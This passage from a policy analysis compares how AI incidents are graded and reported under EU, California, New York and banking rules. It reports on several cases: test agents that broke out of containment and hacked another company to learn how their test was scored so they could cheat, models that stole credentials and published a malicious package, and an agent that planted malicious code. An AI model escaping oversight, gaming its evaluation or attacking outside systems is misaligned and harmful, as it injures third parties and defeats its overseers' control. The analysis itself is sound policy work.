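| Scale | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 test runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs |
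| Discovery | OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in | Anthropic's review; the two organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed | A security alert, with the tests stopped within about an hour |
| How the organisation described it | An unintended byproduct of solving the test, with no effect on OpenAI's customer data or products | "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure | "a serious incident" |

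AISI found no harm but used the strongest language. It wasn't necessarily exaggerating, because it says it assessed each event for its *potential* to cause harm, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. OpenAI's remark about its customers concerns harm that actually occurred, and only part of it, since the main victim was another company.

Anthropic's phrase describes the cause of the incidents, since a "harness" is the software around a model that lets it act. A faulty setup can do as much damage as a badly behaved model. By the time of its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were "operational issues alone". The new diagnosis did not change what had happened to the three organisations.

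The scale figures are just as easy to misread. AISI's share of affected runs is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, yet AISI found less harm. The two organisations ran different tests, and only AISI had intended the models to be online.

### Where the order changes

The illustrative grades below use the Delphi study's anchors for privacy and financial loss. Their ranges are wide because important facts are missing. Possible harm is graded as if whatever stopped it had failed.

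| Event | Realised harm | Possible harm | The missing fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | How many people's data the agents could have reached |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | What else the stolen credentials could open |
| AISI's test and the software project | 1 | 2 to 4 | How many people run the project's software |

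The Hugging Face break-in caused the most realised harm, and AISI's case caused the least. The clean-up at Hugging Face almost certainly cost more than $10,000, so the break-in is at least level 2, and it would be level 3 if the losses passed $1 million. Anthropic's worst case, which involved several hundred rows of data, would be level 2 if each row identified a person.

AISI's case could move from last place to first if incidents are graded by possible harm. The malicious code could have done little damage if only a few hundred hobbyists run the project's software, but if millions of people run it, the maintainer may have prevented something worse than anything at Hugging Face. The agent did the same thing either way, so the grade depends on how many people run the software.

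The same kind of reversal may occur among Anthropic's own three incidents. Anthropic says the one with the several hundred rows had the most serious impact. In another, a model published the malicious package on a public registry, where anyone could have downloaded it for about an hour. That seems more dangerous, but few people had any reason to install the package, because its name came from a fictional company's instructions and matched no real package. A security company's automated scanner installed it anyway, and the model used the credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. The obscure name limited the possible harm, but the kind of company that installed the package increased it.

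OpenAI's staff had to judge possible harm while events were still unfolding. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring alert led them to agents that were probing the research network and leaving each other messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. That was reasonable given the damage so far, but a poor answer to the question of what agents that behaved this way might do next. After an outage in early July, OpenAI halted the tests and made repairs. It resumed testing on July 7, and the agents found another way out within days. Nobody can say whether stopping in June would have prevented the break-in, though OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

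Realised harm can also be disputed. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that no harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge", but a stolen password can cause damage months later. The table's figures for Hugging Face come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood didn't check them, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, although agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

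### What an event reveals

METR and Redwood's work is more useful for understanding what an event reveals about the models, which neither kind of harm covers. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. This motive makes no difference to Hugging Face's losses, but it matters a great deal for predicting what similar models will do.

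Novelty also explains much of the concern at AISI, which had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A harmless event can be far more informative than a death from a fault that everyone already knew about. A single grade for both harm and novelty would hide this difference, so novelty needs its own field.

Near-miss rules often rely on this kind of value without stating it. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists AISI's case as an incident, although nobody identified any harm. This fits the database's rule on near harm because a person outside the system stopped the malicious code. The OECD would classify the case as a hazard. Gomez and colleagues value near misses mainly for what they reveal about weak controls in other systems.

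Gomez and colleagues' eight criteria, published before these events were disclosed, would sort the three cases differently again. An assessor could escalate OpenAI's case immediately under criterion 3, because agents had evaded the controls meant to contain them. Another assessor might object that OpenAI could still shut the agents down, which is the reason Gomez and colleagues gave for not applying this criterion to the coding agent that attacked a maintainer. AISI's case would lead to an alert if the software project had enough users for the possible harm to reach level 4. Otherwise, the assessor would discard it.

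Criterion 6 calls for escalation when harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions, whatever its severity. If two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case are in different countries, an incident at level 1 or 2 would require an international response, while a near miss that could have reached level 5 would get only an alert.

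## Who assigns the grade and what it sets in motion

An AI company usually grades its own incidents first, and that grade can determine whether anyone outside the company hears of them. Syslog originators also grade their own messages, but if a program marks every message critical, the worst likely result is that an annoyed operator changes a filter. By contrast, a company that calls its own incident serious may have to report it to a regulator within days and answer questions about it for months. In the dispute over Fable 5, the model was offline for 19 days because of how officials viewed a single finding.

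### Reasons to grade low or high

Suppose a company learns of a borderline incident and considers keeping quiet. Its expected penalty is:

Expected penalty = p × q × F

Here p is the chance that the regulator learns of the incident from someone else, q is the chance that it then decides the company should have reported the incident, and F is the fine. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) caps F at $1 million per violation. If p is 30% and q is 50%, the expected fine for not reporting is at most $150,000, which is less than many companies would lose if one large customer left. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that in the EU, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. With the same odds, a company with a turnover of $10 billion would face an expected fine of at most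 $45 million.

Both figures are too high, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. But the formula shows why a vague threshold favours companies that grade low. The vagueness reduces q, because a company can always argue that it read the definition differently.

Other people have reasons to grade high. Many companies pay outside researchers more for more severe flaws. A hospital facing a lawsuit would rather blame its software than its pharmacists, and an official who dismisses a report that later proves important will have to explain why. Even the company may over-report if the fines are large and it can't tell where the threshold is. A national authority in the EU has seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report, so many trivial reports would leave it less time for the rest.

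In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis, whose firm sells AI compliance training, checked the event against the legal definition and found no category that clearly fit. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights law. But OpenAI had just told the public that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the definition would have looked bad.

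If Hennis is right, publicity raised the grade. OpenAI might have decided differently about an event that nobody outside the company had noticed. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company filed it promptly.

### Who sees the event and who sees the harm

The developer may have a transcript of the invented drug dose, but the patient suffers the harm and may never learn that software suggested the dose. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

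Taking reports from more groups can fill gaps in an incident database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study of aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7% that others had filed. An AI incident database that took reports only from developers would probably miss more than that, because an airline can at least see damage to its aircraft, while a developer may not see the harm its system causes.

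The EU's AI Act leaves most of the first assessment to the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. It must then investigate, which includes assessing the risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the organisation using the system can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to that organisation. A hospital in that position would have to decide, without seeing the model's logs, whether the model contributed to a death.

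SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public, who are the people most likely to know about the harm.

### The European deadlines

The AI Act doesn't define "incident", but it does define a serious one. An AI system must directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current deadlines, which count from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

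| What happened | Latest day for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 |
| A death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

This is a severity scale with three levels, each with an action attached. The deadlines make more sense as a ranking by urgency than by harm, because a disruption that kills nobody has a shorter deadline than a death. A regulator can't undo a death, but a failing power grid can do more damage tomorrow.

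The top level also includes some possible harm. Under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), an infringement can count as widespread even if it is only *likely* to harm people in three member states. Otherwise the definition requires actual harm, so a wrong dose that the pharmacist catches is not a serious incident.

A company can't easily under-grade a death, because somebody has either died or not, but it can dispute the cause. In the other categories it can also dispute whether the harm was "serious", and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) names the difficulty of applying that threshold uniformly as a key problem. A blackout that ends after eight hours may be serious but not irreversible, in which case someone reading the definition literally would not count it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft guidance considers how significant the damaged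 property was and whether the damage is permanent. Context therefore matters, but the company is the first to judge it.

The Act also sends many incidents to other regulators. If the hospital's ordering tool is a medical device, its provider reports a death under the rules for medical devices and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, describes a similar arrangement for critical infrastructure that already has equivalent reporting rules. An authority that collects Article 73 reports might therefore learn that a power company's AI system discriminated against customers but not that it caused a blackout.

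### When Article 73 starts to matter

The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, the only systems that Article 73 covers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main requirements start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general start date in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives the same interpretation for AI in regulated products.

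It seems that almost nobody has to comply yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital tool that went on sale this autumn would be exempt until such a change, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

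The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. It published a draft almost eight weeks late, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until November 7. It doesn't appear to have published a final version. Companies have some time left before the lack of final guidance hurts them, but they are designing their reporting systems now.

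### The code for general-purpose models

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises them as 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

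The code's levels resemble those of Article 73, but the code adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. A developer has five days to report such a breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category, so a company could argue that a theft that hurts nobody doesn't qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

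The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis points to three places where they matter. One requires a developer to reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. A near miss can therefore lead to work inside the company but not to a report.

### California's thresholds

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of more than $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the threshold, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

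The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose invented doses killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals would meet neither condition, because the deaths would be separate incidents and inventing a dose is not one of the three acts. Those deaths would be level 3 by the Delphi study's anchors if grouped together, but California's definition does not cover harm that accumulates through ordinary mistakes.

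Developers report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

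The harm thresholds vary widely. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and one broken arm is enough for the third. The second refers back to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but that threshold is unclear because a lawyer could argue that any harm counts if the risk behind it was large enough.

The statute defines the first kind in two ways. A company must report a theft of weights only if it physically harms someone, but the whistleblower protections also cover a theft that damages property. An employee could therefore be protected for disclosing a theft that the company has no duty to report.

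Under California's one exception for context, information from a model doesn't create a catastrophic risk if people can already find something substantially similar elsewhere, though other foundation models don't count as a source. This is stricter than the labs' draft scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's main argument about the Amazon finding, that rival models could match it, would not qualify.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Much as in the EU, the shorter deadline depends on how urgent the incident is rather than how much harm it has done.

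### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally set its own threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident instead, but the two states set different deadlines for reporting one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days.

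Fixed definitions help a little here, since one assessment can serve two collectors. The agreement doesn't extend to Europe, as a few examples show. The European column assumes that the postponed rules are in force.

| Event | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An invented dose kills one patient | Report within 10 days, possibly under medical device rules instead | No duty |
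| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Five days under the code, if it is a serious incident at all | No duty |
| Agents break into another company's servers | The same | Only if they also deceived their developer in the way described above |
| A pharmacist catches the invented dose | No report | No duty |

A regulator who counted reports in each place would be counting different things. The American laws cover rare disasters and their warning signs, so most incidents in public databases would never be reported under those laws.

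### What banks have to count

The EU's financial rules show how a law can let context count without leaving it to a company's judgement. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and similar firms to report major computer incidents. A supplementary regulation from 2024 sets the thresholds, which include:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the affected service, or more than 100,000 clients
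- an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical or important function
- an impact in two or more member states
- costs and losses above €100,000

An incident is major if it affects critical services and either crosses at least two thresholds or involves a malicious break-in that could lead to data losses. The firm must then notify its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

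An outage meets the client threshold if it affects either 10% of a service's clients or 100,000 clients. If a service has 50,000 clients, an outage that affects 6,000 of them crosses the 10% limit. At a service with 5 million clients, an outage of the same size crosses neither limit, but one that affects 2% of clients reaches 100,000. The two limits are equal for a service with one million clients. Small firms therefore have to report failures that affect a large share of their clients, even if the number is small, and large firms can't leave out a failure that affects many people just because they have many more clients.

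Requiring two thresholds also avoids a problem Gomez and colleagues encountered in their stress test, because two moderate effects together can make an incident major.

Copying these rules for AI would be harder. A bank knows how many clients it has and when its service stopped. The hospital tool has no downtime when it invents a dose, and a single patient may be far less than 10% of the people the tool affects. DORA also counts every affected client equally, whether the outage stops someone from buying medicine or a concert ticket. But an AI regulator could combine a percentage with an absolute number, as DORA does, for example by requiring a report when a fault exposes 10% of a product's users or 100,000 people to dangerous advice.

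### Having somebody else regrade

If companies have reasons to grade low, an outsider can check their grades. The National Vulnerability Database already does something like this for software flaws, but its scores may sometimes follow the software maker's. A simple precaution is to hide the company's grade from the outsider until the outsider has assigned their own.

The outsider should expect honest disagreement, given how often professionals change their own CVSS ratings. A one-level difference on one incident proves very little, but a pattern is more informative. Suppose a company and a regrader disagree about sixteen incidents, and the company's grade is lower in fifteen of them. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 1 in 3,900. The company might still be sincere and just read the definitions more narrowly,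 but the regulator would know to adjust for the difference.

Regrading reports can't catch incidents that a company never reported, so an auditor also needs access to the internal log. If a company has logged 2,000 events as too minor to report, and 20 of them should have crossed the threshold, an auditor who regrades a random 200 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the company hid just one event, the chance is only 10%. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting repeated misgrading than a single cover-up.

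The auditor's terms matter as much as the sample. METR and Redwood couldn't have regraded the harm at Hugging Face, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover it. European regulators may be better placed, because they can demand information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. He also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

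### Reasons and reporting without blame

A company could also publish the reasons for its grade. SB 53 requires each report to include the reasons why the incident qualifies, but these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only anonymised summaries, which the state must publish every year from January 1, 2027. A company that decides an incident does not qualify doesn't have to explain why to anyone. Those decisions are the most likely to be wrong in the company's favour, so a short written reason for each would be more useful, even if only an auditor could read it.

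People who fear punishment tend to report less. To reduce this fear, the EU's code recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this helps a company survive reporting an incident but doesn't remove all the consequences. That seems right, because newspapers can still write about the incident and customers can still leave.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* questions whether one system can both help people learn from incidents and hold companies accountable. Systems with both goals are rare in the safety-critical industries it reviews, because fines discourage the reports that people would learn from. The paper suggests building separate systems. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and removes their names, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes violations. The FAA generally waives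 the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

For AI, near misses and low-level incidents could go to a body that can't fine anyone, while deaths and other serious harm go to a regulator. Companies would then have less reason to under-grade ordinary incidents but more reason to under-grade those near the boundary, where a grade one level higher would send the incident to the regulator and expose the company to fines. Tying the boundary to facts that outsiders can check, such as a death or a hospital stay, would make this under-grading harder.

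### The voluntary commitments of 2026

AI companies have recently promised auditors and alerts but have said little about thresholds for reporting incidents. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline comes with a level at which a company must report an incident, although the standards could still set one.

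In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. Unless the signatories agree on what "serious" means, each company will decide for itself which incidents deserve an alert, and a year with few alerts could mean either that little went wrong or that companies graded their incidents low.
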